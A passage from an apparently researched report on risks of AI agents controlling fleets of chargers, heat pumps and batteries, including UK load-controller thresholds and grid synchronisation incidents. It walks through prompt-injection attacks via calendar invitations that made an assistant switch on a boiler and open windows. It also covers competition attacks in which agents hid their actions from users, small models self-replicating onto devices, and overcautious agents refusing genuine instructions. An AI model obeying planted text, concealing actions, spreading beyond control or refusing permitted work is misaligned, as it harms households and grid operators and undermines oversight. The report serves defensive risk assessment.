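For each group, the available swing is the largest swing multiplied by the share of devices that could respond at that hour. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the chargers, half of the heat pumps and nine-tenths of the batteries could respond. The available swing is then 70 megawatts from chargers, 60 from heat pumps and 180 from batteries, or 310 in all. On these assumptions, batteries make up a fifth of the installed power but more than half of the available swing. A company would use shares from its own records instead.

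The agent normally cannot switch the full 310 megawatts, because that is the difference between two extremes and the fleet will usually be somewhere between them. If half of the available chargers and all of the available heat pumps are running and the batteries are idle, the fleet draws 95 megawatts. The agent could then raise consumption by 125 megawatts or lower it by 185. An inventory should include both figures, because a grid may have less reserve against a surplus than against a shortage, as in Sweden.

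Past averages are a poor guide to these shares, partly because the agent changes them. If it moves every car to the same cheap hour, far more cars than usual will charge at once. After a long pause, most of the heat pumps may need to run at the same time. The highest share on record is a safer basis than the average. For a permission lasting months, installed power and the largest swing are safer still, since neither depends on the weather or on customers' habits.

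Physical limits can justify a lower figure. According to DESNZ, a local controller at public charging sites limits the total power to protect the nearby network. If ten 50-kilowatt chargers share a 300-kilowatt limit, the company can fairly count 300 kilowatts instead of 500, provided the agent can't change the limit.

### How Britain counts load towards 300 megawatts

Clause 6 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) sets out the method of counting towards Britain's planned threshold. It defines a company's "potential electrical control" as the maximum flow of electricity its signals could cause into all the relevant appliances it manages, plus the maximum flow they could cause out of them. Explanatory notes from the science and technology ministry, DSIT (2025), describe the sum in the same way. The UK Parliament's *Running List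 of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which goes up to 21 August, contains no proposed change to the clause.

For the example fleet, the maximum flow in is 500 megawatts and the maximum flow out is 100. Together they give an official count of 600 megawatts, which is twice the threshold and the same as the largest swing.

The accompanying guidance is less clear. The UK government's June 2026 consultation on large load controllers describes the total as the sum of the appliances' "nameplate capacity", meaning the manufacturer's rating. Read plainly, that counts each battery once and gives 500 megawatts. This fleet exceeds the threshold either way, but a fleet half the size would meet it only under the Bill's formula, which gives exactly 300 megawatts, compared with 250 for the plain sum. DESNZ's draft guidance refers readers to the statutory definition, so 300 looks like the right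 answer. An example with batteries would settle this, but the consultation's example is a company with more than 6,000 public chargers at 50 kilowatts each, where the question doesn't arise if power flows only one way.

The official figure does not take availability into account. If a company with the example fleet showed that it never has more than 310 megawatts to move at once, its figure would still be 600 megawatts. In the consultation, the government accepts that some companies control less in practice than their appliances' combined rating, but it prefers the rating because every company can calculate it the same way. Capability that a company never uses also counts. The consultation asks companies whether technical limits stop them from controlling their full capacity, so the government may still refine the method. Only devices connected to the grid in Great Britain count.

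The list of relevant appliances covers electric vehicles, their charge points, battery storage, electrical heating and virtual power plants, which are groups of small devices that software runs as if they were one power station. Electrical heating includes several kinds of heat pump, hot water cylinders and storage heaters. A car and its charger are both on the list, although the same 7 kilowatts pass through both. The Bill measures flow into all the appliances "taken together", which suggests counting those kilowatts once.

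The official count doesn't list factory furnaces, pumps or solar panels by name. Some may count as part of a virtual power plant, but the government's draft definition of a virtual power plant refers to assets individually too small for utility-scale use, which might not fit a large furnace. If an agent controls 200 megawatts of chargers and 200 megawatts of furnaces, its own inventory totals 400 megawatts, but the official count for its operator might be only 200.

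The official count also leaves out much indirect authority. Under the consultation's proposals, sending software updates to appliances would not by itself make a manufacturer a load controller. Sending out tariff, weather or carbon data would not make a company one either, unless it also configures how the appliances respond. These exclusions make sense in a law that would otherwise regulate every weather service, but anyone deciding what an AI agent may do has reason to keep a separate, wider inventory that includes indirect authority.

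The threshold is still a useful measure, because it is public and any company can apply it. The government developed it with NESO for a grid already in a vulnerable state, so a controller above it deserves closer attention but could not necessarily make a healthy grid fail. The consultation cites an estimate that 8 to 22 organisations would be above the threshold in the first year, with a central figure of 11. That estimate relies on market analysis from 2023, and fleets have grown quickly since.

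### The size of existing fleets

The best-documented fleet belongs to customers of the software company Kraken. In March 2025, Kraken reported on its engineering blog that it could control more than 270,000 devices with over 1.7 gigawatts of load, up from fewer than a thousand devices a few years earlier (Kraken, 2025). By July, the platform had more than 500,000 devices and 2 gigawatts (Evison, 2025, *Kraken hits 2GW for Virtual Power Plant*). In December, Kraken announced a total of 5.7 gigawatts, with 2.5 from home devices and 3.2 from generation and grid-scale batteries (Kraken, 2025, *No coal for Christmas!*).

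The home devices alone total more than eight times the British threshold, although some are in other countries and wouldn't count towards it. The home figures look more like installed power than power available to switch at any moment, although the company calls all 5.7 gigawatts controllable in real time. The March total averages about 6.3 kilowatts per device, close to the full rating of a home car charger, and the company can't have had every car connected and charging at once. By July, the average had fallen to about 4 kilowatts, perhaps because the count included more small devices. The number of devices had nearly doubled while the power had risen by less than a fifth, which is a good reason to keep inventories in megawatts rather than device counts.

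There is much less public data on industrial load. Voice of Renewables reports that Kraken's platform also coordinates industrial loads, but gives no amount. Stone's *Flexitricity virtual power plant portfolio passes 1GW milestone* describes another company's portfolio of more than a gigawatt, which combines storage with demand response at its own and customers' sites. An outsider can't work out from either source how much factory equipment one piece of software can switch.

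Kraken describes its platform as AI-powered, which could mean a forecasting model, a scheduling algorithm, or an agent built on a language model. These figures therefore show how much load automated software already controls, but don't show how much of that load language models control.

### Why a count of each home misses the total

A home with one charger, one heat pump and one battery from the example fleet has 14 kilowatts of installed capacity and a largest swing of 19 kilowatts. An AI assistant that can reach only that home can't disturb the national grid. But about 16,000 such homes on one platform have a combined largest swing of 300 megawatts, and someone who assessed the assistant from a single home's inventory would miss this.

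Counting by energy supplier can fail in the same way. Kraken names Octopus Energy, E.ON Next and the German supplier MAINGAU among the companies that use its home service. Industrial News' *Kraken’s virtual power plant hits 2GW milestone* says the platform also runs around half of the UK's grid-scale batteries, through many partners. Suppose three British suppliers each have 150 megawatts on a shared platform. Each is below the threshold, but the platform can switch 450 megawatts.

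The Bill before the UK Parliament covers this case by treating an authorised intermediary as a load controller in its own right, so the platform would have to count all 450 megawatts. If the platform could alter the suppliers' signals but had no authorisation to do so, it would not count as a load controller. That distinction suits a law about responsibility, but it doesn't help with an agent that goes wrong, because a mistaken command can go wherever the system technically allows. The UK government warns that widespread use of common platforms among large load controllers increases the risk from tampered updates.

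A company can avoid the gap by also building its inventory starting from the devices. For each device, it lists every organisation and agent that can change its consumption, including those that can do so only through a price, a setting or an update. It then adds up the devices behind each shared platform, vendor cloud and update service. If an agent can command one of those systems, its authority is the total behind that system, even if the agent was meant to serve only a few homes.

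## How an agent comes to send a harmful command

An outsider can cause a harmful command by planting instructions in something the agent reads, using a stolen key that gives access to too many devices, or breaking into the platform that carries the commands. The agent can also send one without an outsider's involvement, because it misunderstands its user or acts on wrong information about the devices. Researchers have measured hidden instructions and misunderstood requests in some detail, but the public evidence on stolen keys and compromised platforms comes mostly from incidents.

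### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) give the clearest demonstration on real household equipment in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They tested Google's Gemini assistants on their own accounts and in their own home. The attacker, who needed to know only the target's email address, sent a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document containing a planted instruction. Nothing happened until the user asked the assistant an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up. The assistant then read the invitation along with the genuine events and treated the planted text as an instruction. In the home-control tests, it turned on a boiler, opened the windows and switched on the lights.

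Gemini's design included a protection against this. One component read the calendar, another operated home devices, and only a central model could start either of them. The calendar component had no authority over the boiler, but it returned its output, including the planted text, to the central model. Anyone who could add an event to the calendar could therefore reach the boiler, although no list of permissions would have shown this.

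Nassi and colleagues rated the risks using a security standard adapted from the car industry. They scored 14 attacks on how much harm each could do and how easy it would be to carry out. The harm score was the worst of four ratings (financial, operational, safety and privacy), and the ease score averaged six factors, including the skill, equipment and preparation an attacker would need. Ten of the 14 attacks rated high risk or worse. Opening the windows rated critical, because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the occupants. Attacks on the boiler and the lights rated high. The scores measure harm to one household, and the method has no category for effects on the grid.

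The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It extended user confirmation to sensitive operations, including device control, and improved its detection of planted instructions and suspicious links. Google says it then reran the original attacks with many variations and confirmed that the defences worked. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working. Google has since replaced the Gemini models of that period, so the study is evidence of how such an attack works, but not of how today's assistant would behave.

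Nassi and colleagues also judged, without testing, how much risk would remain if an assistant had five protections at once. The risk fell to low for the boiler and lights, and to medium for the windows. Their estimate assumes that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation.

User confirmation works for a single household. Someone who asks an agent about meetings and is then asked to approve turning on the boiler will probably notice something is wrong. An agent that schedules 40,000 car chargers overnight has nobody to ask for confirmation, and an employee who had to approve each command would soon stop reading the commands.

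*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each attempt, the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. Some of the 41 scenarios involved home automation. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent's reply to the user also hid what it had done.

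Every model failed some of the time. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate. They succeeded more often against agents that call software tools (4.8%), the setting closest to device control, than against agents that operate a screen (3.1%) or write code (2.5%). The paper gives no separate rate for home automation.

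Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for a single attempt because the participants had unusual advantages. They saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked companies to turn off their additional filters, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. But an attacker can try more than once, and successes accumulated at a steady pace throughout the competition. Participants eventually succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These counts probably matter more than the rate per attempt to someone giving an agent authority over devices.

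Newer models have replaced the ones in the competition, and there is some evidence of progress. When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer current either. But the study found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. A company can't assume that a more capable model is harder to mislead, so it needs current test results for the model it plans to use.

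Dziemian and colleagues conclude that protection must also come from the system around the model, and their results support this. A failure in one attempt out of 200 may be tolerable in an assistant that drafts emails, but it is far too frequent if the model is the only safeguard against a stranger using text to control a few hundred megawatts of load.

Misleading text or speech can also reach an agent without an attacker. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) staged scenes in which a television, a screen or a conversation between two people contained something that resembled a command. Only three of the 17 scenes they scored called for the agent to act. Most of the nine AI set-ups acted wrongly in at most one of the other 14 scenes, but one that also received a written transcript of the speech acted wrongly in four. The researchers estimated that conventional detectors,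 which react to a keyword or a body position, would have acted in all 17 scenes, but they did not run any.

The AI set-ups were too cautious to be useful. Eight of the nine carried out none of the three actions that the scenes called for, and all nine failed to raise the alarm when someone fell. The models were fairly small, and seventeen scenes are too few for the percentages to mean much. Still, the study shows that scoring such agents on overall accuracy can be misleading, because a program that always refuses would have been right 82% of the time. Refusals can also leave a grid operator short of power it has paid for, if a load controller has sold its batteries' output as reserve and the agent rejects a genuine instruction to discharge.

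### Keys that open too many devices

A valid key can cause harm when someone steals it or when it covers more than its holder needs.

News reports in February 2026 described a hobbyist who, while using an AI coding tool, found that he could reach thousands of strangers' robot vacuums. The check that should have limited each user to their own devices was missing or too loose, a flaw the AI tool didn't create. The case suggests that people without specialist training can now come across such flaws while working on something else, and an AI agent exploring an unfamiliar interface for its user might do the same.

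Robot vacuums draw so little power that even thousands of them would have no noticeable effect on the grid. The same fault at a company that makes car chargers would be more serious, though still small on a national scale. Five thousand home chargers at 7 kilowatts each draw 35 megawatts, about 2% of the largest single loss Britain prepares for.

The Gemini study is also partly a case of excessive authority. The assistant didn't need control of the boiler to answer a question about meetings, but it had that control throughout the conversation. Narrower credentials would have limited the damage whether or not the model detected the planted text.

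Prompt injection can also be used to steal data. Nassi and colleagues got the assistant to send a user's email subjects and meeting titles to an outside server. An agent could disclose a key in the same way if the key appeared anywhere in the text the model processes. If the software around the model holds the key and attaches it to each command, the model has no key to disclose. An intruder could still misuse the agent while it is running, but could not take the key and use it later.

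### A compromised platform

An agent's commands pass through the vendor cloud, any intermediary, and the device's own software. Someone who controls one of these can change a command after the agent has sent it, or send a new one without involving the agent. The agent's log will then show correct behaviour while the devices do something else. Neither a better model nor a check on what the agent writes protects against this.

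The closest real example is the December 2025 attack on Poland's renewable energy sector, though the available accounts don't mention an AI agent. Tampered updates on shared platforms also belong here, as do the delayed signals in the German laboratory study.

A platform can also mislead the agent. If the platform reports that 10,000 batteries are full when they are empty, a well-designed agent may order them to discharge and then rely on power they cannot supply. The decision would look sensible to the agent's operator, given the data the agent had.

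In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned of another way household devices could come under outside control. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the company had tested whether small AI models could spread from one cheap gadget to the next without human help. Developers can shut down the largest models, which run in data centres, but anyone can download a small open model, and no company controls where it runs. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying, "A replicator like this would be challenging to shut down."

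The small models in Anthropic's tests could manage many of the steps but not the whole process. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, completed the process on a simulated network of eight machines in four trials out of five. Anthropic estimated that a small model could match that by the end of 2026. It expected such a program to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days.

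Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, rejected the conclusion, objecting that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs were explicitly ordered to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a forecast for real homes, where at least some devices have a password. They are weaker objections to Anthropic's observation that small models are improving at the separate steps.

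The tests Nolan describes involved no heaters or chargers, and spreading between television boxes doesn't give a program control of anything that draws much power. For someone deciding what an AI agent may do, the warning mainly shows that permissions restrict an agent that uses the company's credentials, but have no effect on software already running inside a device without using any.

### Requests that the agent misunderstands

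Ordinary mistakes are easier to measure than attacks. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, gave 13 models 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with no attacker present. The simulator carried out each command and compared the result with the goal. A model failed a task involving devices if it changed any device it should have left alone.

The table shows success rates for five of the models when they had to look up the home's state themselves, as an agent in a real home would.

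| Model | Simple control | Several devices | Unclear requests | Scheduled rules | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 84.4% | 92.0% | 64.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 81.2% | 91.3% | 68.7% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 49.3% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.3% | 52.8% | 85.3% | 64.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.3% | 45.6% | 72.0% | 21.3% | 56.5% |

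Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released newer models since these tests, so the current rates are probably better. The pattern across tasks is more likely to last than the figures. Models did well when a user named one device and one action, but worse when they had to select several devices by a condition, such as every fan in a humid room except the one in the hallway. Instructions to a load controller often require this kind of selection, such as pausing all the chargers in one district except those whose cars are nearly empty.

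The models did worst on scheduled rules, which are standing instructions that take effect at a set time or when a sensor detects a certain condition. No model in the study got more than 71% of them right in any set-up. A wrong rule can do more harm than a single wrong command because it runs again each time its condition is met, possibly weeks after anyone last looked at it.

A failed task doesn't necessarily produce a harmful command. *SMH-Bench* sorts the failures of DeepSeek V3.2 by type, and the most common is missing or malformed output, which often means nothing happens. Other failures are more dangerous, such as acting when the model should have asked the user what they meant. The failure rates are therefore best read as an upper limit on how often these models would switch the wrong thing in such tasks.

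The paper also reports that models make more mistakes in larger homes. When the best model received a full summary of the home at the start, its success rate fell from 95.3% in small homes to 83.8% in the largest, which had 135 devices. A drop is plausible, but its size is doubtful, because the model's average over all homes in that set-up was 83.5%, lower than either figure.

*Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) tested an agent on a task closer to the grid, scheduling household appliances. The agent received a request in ordinary language, fetched the day's Austrian electricity prices and scheduled the appliances for the cheapest hours. The study tried three open models and compared their schedules with the best possible ones, calculated by conventional means.

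Each of the three models scheduled a washing machine perfectly in all five runs. When the request also included a dishwasher and a car charger, Llama 3.3 70B still succeeded every time. Qwen3 32B scheduled all three appliances in only one run, and in that run it didn't find the cheapest hours for the car. GPT-OSS 120B never scheduled all three, and in four runs it scheduled only the washing machine.

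The researchers also asked the models a question about prices and could check the answers against the day's most expensive three-hour period. Without specific guidance, none of the models answered correctly in any run. With a one-line hint about which tool to use, Llama used the right tool in every run but still answered incorrectly each time. With full instructions, all three models answered correctly in every run. The difference came from a few lines in the agent's standing instructions, which a company might edit without treating the edit as a change to a control system.

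The study is small, with 75 runs on one day for one simulated household, and newer models have since overtaken all three it tested. The cheapest hours also fell before the car's deadline, so the runs don't show whether an agent would pay more to have the car ready on time. El Makroum and colleagues say a real system would need safeguards in the devices themselves that work regardless of what the model produces.

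The paper's design also shows why prompt injection is hard to avoid in this kind of work. The agent reads calendar event titles to work out when the car must be ready, and such titles carried the instructions in the Gemini attacks on home devices. The paper describes three layers of protection, but they check what the user types. Calendar text also needs checking, as does anything else that people outside the household can write.

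### A wrong picture of the devices

An agent can interpret a request correctly and still do harm if it is wrong about what the devices are doing. It may record a group of heat pumps as off when the pumps are running, or treat a command as failed when the confirmation is late.

*SMH-Bench* offers some indirect evidence. It tested every model both with a summary of the whole home and with little more than a list of rooms and devices. In the second case, the model had to look up everything else. Looking things up helped a lot with unclear requests, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 61.3% to 91.3%. For scheduled rules, the effect depended on the model. GPT-5.4 fell from 65.3% to 49.3%, while DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 52.0% to 64.0%. An agent with access to accurate information may therefore still fail to look up the part it needs.

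Both set-ups were easier than controlling a real fleet, because the simulator gave accurate, up-to-date answers and rejected commands that a device couldn't carry out. Real devices go offline, and their last report may be hours old. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a model detects that a reading is too old to trust.

When an agent is wrong about the state of its devices, a command that states a final setting is safer than one that states a change, especially over an unreliable connection. Suppose an agent sends a command to lower the temperature setting in 60,000 homes, receives no confirmation and sends it again. If the command was "lower by two degrees", the setting is now four degrees lower in the homes that received it both times. If it was "set to 18 degrees", the repeat changes nothing.

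### From one home to a fleet

Almost all of this evidence concerns one agent and one home. Nassi and colleagues operated real equipment, but only their own. The competition tested one conversation at a time, and the two studies of ordinary errors used simulated households. The robot vacuum case involved thousands of real devices, but it showed only that one person could reach them, not that an AI agent had sent them a harmful command. None of these studies shows an agent's mistake, or an attack on an agent, changing the electricity consumption of a large fleet of devices.

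Nassi and colleagues argue that their attack would take almost no extra effort to scale up, since the sender only has to send more invitations. This is plausible for reaching many people, but the argument is weaker for affecting the grid. Calendar settings differ between users, and each assistant would act only after its user next consulted it, so the boilers would come on at scattered times. Google's later protections also apply to all its users at once.

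The effect of a single-home error rate on a fleet depends on how the company has arranged its agents. Take the 40,000 car chargers from the earlier example, which total 280 megawatts, and suppose that an agent makes a serious scheduling error on one night in a hundred. If each charger has its own agent and the errors are independent, about 400 chargers, or 2.8 megawatts, are scheduled wrongly on a typical night. If one agent schedules them all, all 280 megawatts are scheduled wrongly on one night in a hundred, and none on the other nights. Both arrangements average 2.8 megawatts of error a night, but only the second could produce an error large enough to matter to a national grid.

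Separate agents give this protection only if their errors are independent, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. In El Makroum and colleagues' study, the models mostly repeated the same mistake from run to run, as one would expect when they start from the same instructions and prices. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of nearly identical attack texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Forty thousand home agents that share a model, a set of instructions and an update schedule may therefore behave much more like a single agent than one would expect from their number.

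## When many agents act at the same moment without an attacker

A fleet's devices can switch together even when nobody attacks them and every agent works as intended. Grids depend on customers switching devices at different times. Kettles and heaters go on and off all day, and most of the changes in demand cancel out because the owners don't coordinate. The changes stop cancelling out when many devices respond to the same thing, such as a shared default setting, the start of the hour, a price, a fault that every device detects at once, or a software update.

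Simple automation has already changed electricity supply or demand by several gigawatts at once without an attacker, or come close to it. The best-documented cases involve solar inverters in Germany, power station schedules across Europe and data centres in Virginia. The official reports don't list an AI agent as a cause.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required small generators on Germany's local networks, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if grid frequency rose to 50.2 hertz, according to Döring of the consultancy Ecofys. High frequency means surplus power, so the rule made sense for any single installation, and solar capacity was then too small to matter. By 2012, Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity. If frequency had reached 50.2 hertz on a sunny day, the panels following the rule would have switched off together, turning the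 surplus into a sudden shortage.

Published figures for that shortage differ. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), says around 9 gigawatts of solar power would have shut down, while the European grid's balancing reserve could cover up to 3 gigawatts. Döring gives a worst case of about 14 gigawatts. The 9-gigawatt figure matches the capacity Germany decided to convert, which *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by the network operation body FNN, puts at about 315,000 systems and 9 gigawatts. FNN left out rooftop systems of 10 kilowatts or less, which may explain part of the difference from Döring's figure.

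Frequency in Germany had already reached the 50.2 hertz trigger during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006, but the country had little solar power to lose at those times.

Correcting the rule was slow because the setting was inside the equipment, and FNN expected technicians to visit most sites. It planned for 8,500 to 11,000 conversions a month over about three years, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. That comes to between 306,000 and 396,000 systems over three years, which roughly fits both the earlier count and the total of about 400,000 that Döring later gave. A 2012 ordinance set a deadline of the end of 2014, but the work fell behind because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers, as pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports.

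The preferred repair made inverters reduce their output gradually as frequency rises. Where that wasn't practical, technicians gave different types of inverter different shutdown frequencies. pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* says that the older systems above 10 kilowatts no longer all shut down at 50.2 hertz. Engineers had also found a second shared setting. According to BMWi, wind farms and other small plants with a combined 27 gigawatts would have disconnected if frequency fell to 49.5 hertz.

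This automation used only fixed thresholds, with no AI agent making decisions, and engineers found the danger by calculation before it caused a mass shutdown. The rule was harmless when Germany adopted it but became dangerous as the number of panels grew. An AI agent's default settings can become dangerous in the same way, so a company has reason to review them whenever its fleet grows.

### Frequency swings at the change of the hour

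In continental Europe, companies trade electricity in blocks of fixed length. Power stations move to their new output at the start of each block, while demand changes gradually, so for a few minutes there is too much power or too little. *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that frequency could move by up to 0.2 hertz from peak to trough around the change of the hour. These swings accounted for about 85% of all deviations larger than 0.075 hertz.

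The swings are predictable, but they use up reserve that operators hold for failures. On 9 January 2019, a telecommunication line failed, and a German control system went on using old readings for four lines to Austria. By 21:02 the next day, this error was lowering frequency by about 0.06 hertz. A large swing at the change of the hour then took frequency down to 49.808 hertz, compared with the nominal 50. The swing therefore contributed roughly 0.13 hertz, about twice as much as the fault.

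In France, an automatic scheme cut the consumption of industrial customers with interruptible contracts by 1,250 megawatts within five seconds and by about 1,700 megawatts after 30 seconds. ENTSO-E says nearly all the fast reserve was in use by then, and the grid couldn't have absorbed another large failure without cutting supply to more customers. It blames the incident on market rules, inadequate monitoring and the frozen readings. The automation consisted of generation schedules and conventional control loops.

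On 1 October 2025, Europe's day-ahead market switched from hourly to quarter-hourly blocks. Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues compared the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024 in *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2026). The time grid frequency spent at least 0.075 hertz away from 50 hertz fell from 5.72 hours in the 2024 period to 2.31 hours in the 2025 period. Three months is a short test, and falls of similar size had occurred in earlier years. But the summer of 2025, just before the change, had been unusually bad, so a general improvement is a less likely explanation.

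The reform also strengthened the quarter-hourly pattern, as expected when four smaller steps replace one large one. It left a dip at 22:00 almost unchanged. Böttcher and colleagues suggest that wind turbines cause this dip by slowing down at that time to comply with night-time noise limits.

AI agents that buy electricity by the quarter-hour will have the same reason to act at the start of a quarter-hour. If a fleet of car chargers all started at the beginning of the cheapest one, they would add their whole load in one step, and a charger can reach full power much faster than most power stations can.

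### Data centres in Virginia

On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the area served by the utility Dominion. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reports in its *Incident Review* that automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service while the fault was still there, and that voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's own protection worked correctly.

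Many data centres in the area had equipment that counted voltage dips. Three dips within a minute would typically switch a data centre to backup power, where it stayed until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres. According to *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), the loss was spread across about 60 connection points, none of which lost more than 85 megawatts. A company that sets its counter to three to protect its servers may not know that its neighbours have chosen the same number.

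Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, because the eastern North American grid is enormous. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to bring it down.

A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the regional grid, puts the 2026 loss at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest of its kind in PJM's history. After a line failed, one group of data centres moved 2,970 megawatts to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group to move another 1,099 megawatts. (The two figures add up to more than PJM's total, and Dominion calls its findings preliminary.) Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that the frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz and that PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. A smaller grid would have had more trouble; Britain, for example, prepares for losses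 less than half as large.

Backup-power controls did the switching in these events. Some of the buildings may have been running AI models, but neither NERC nor PJM attributes the disconnections to an AI system.

Load can also return all at once. NERC reports no serious difficulty with reconnection in 2024, but warns that uncontrolled reconnection could cause trouble in future. It recommends that operators agree with large customers on how fast they reconnect. Staggered restarts serve the same purpose for fleets of household devices.

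### Heaters and cars that follow one price

A long period of high prices can synchronise water heaters much as an outage does, because in both cases the tanks cool together. *Mean Field Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads as Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2025) simulates a large group of heaters whose electricity costs more between 8 am and 8 pm. The heaters warm their tanks fully before 8 am and mostly stay off during the day. By 8 pm most tanks are so cold that the heaters have to restart. When the researchers divided the heaters into three groups with different cheap hours, the evening peak in demand became smoother.

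Electric cars have a similar problem. *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) models cars that share one transformer and pay a price that falls as solar output rises. If there is no congestion and a car's software has the true price, its best plan is to charge in the cheapest periods before departure. But if every car does this, too many may choose the same period for the transformer to supply, and some will have to make a new plan. The researchers therefore train each car's software to learn from failed attempts as well as from the price.

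Language models can produce the same effect. In El Makroum and colleagues' test, the best model scheduled the appliances for the cheapest hours every time. If a thousand homes used that agent with the same prices and deadlines, their appliances would start together, and each agent would still get a perfect score on the test.

*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) points out that the best schedule for a home with solar panels doesn't depend on the wholesale price alone. Such differences between homes would spread demand a little. The paper also notes that in most systems the language model only handles the request, and a conventional optimiser makes the final schedule. Giving each home a different language model would do little to spread demand in those systems, because the optimiser and the price would stay the same.

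### A scenario of interacting AI agents

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical grid with AI agents at every level. Household appliances are agents, and a home energy manager coordinates them. Virtual power plants trade on behalf of many homes. Other agents forecast demand, relieve overloaded lines and allocate reserve for national grids. The paper explicitly assumes that these agents exist. According to the paper, human operators currently run the national grid with the help of conventional software.

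They describe several ways such a system could go wrong. Herding is the closest to the events in Europe and Virginia. In that scenario, a favourable weather forecast leads several trading programs to buy electricity. The price rises, other programs follow the trend, and news of the rise attracts more buyers until the price collapses. In another scenario, pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the companies that use them.

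The study cites evidence for parts of this. Some of the work it cites shows that trading software can already turn news into orders and place them automatically. Chang and colleagues, whom it also cites, found that participants in energy markets copied one another more during crises and large oil price swings. That research covers market participants in general, so it doesn't show AI agents herding on a power grid. Darius and colleagues add that they don't claim mature trading agents would follow prices blindly.

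A price bubble caused by herding costs people money, but it disturbs the grid's physical balance, and therefore its frequency, only if many devices or power stations respond to the price at once. The water heater simulation makes such a response plausible for household devices, although its price followed a fixed daily pattern and did not involve trading agents.

### Whether agents would behave more alike than timers

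Agents built on the same model can't act in unison more than timers with identical settings, which already switch together. Thermostats each follow the temperature of their own room or tank, so they switch at different times unless an outage or a price brings them together. An agent that overrides thermostats based on a common forecast could make the devices act more alike than they do now.

Mori and Johnson (2026) offer some experimental evidence in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, although their agents shared an abstract resource and saw no electricity prices. In each round, three or four language-model agents separately decided whether to request a unit from a supply that could serve only one or two of them. They saw recent totals but couldn't communicate. Larger models overloaded the supply 72.5% of the time and smaller models 53.8%. If each agent had requested units at random, with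 odds matched to the supply, the rate would have been 25.9% with three agents and one unit, or 31.25% with four agents and two units.

Mori and Johnson argue that agents with the same history and similar reasoning reach the same decision. That may be part of the explanation, but the scoring also encouraged overloads, because an agent that held back earned a point only if the others overloaded the supply. If three independent agents shared one unit and played the balanced random strategy for that game, each would make a request half the time, and they would overload the supply in half the rounds even if they reasoned differently. The smaller models overloaded it at close to that rate. The larger models did worse, but the comparison between sizes was not fully controlled, the groups were tiny, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

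There is also a good argument that capable agents would spread demand better than timers do. In *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026), every vehicle runs the same learned controller, which uses the vehicle's battery level, route progress, time left in the shift and public reports of congestion at nearby chargers. Vehicles in different situations can make different choices, so they coordinate without a central planner. The paper attributes this coordination to the information each vehicle receives and the rule that turns it into an action, rather than to any particular learning method.

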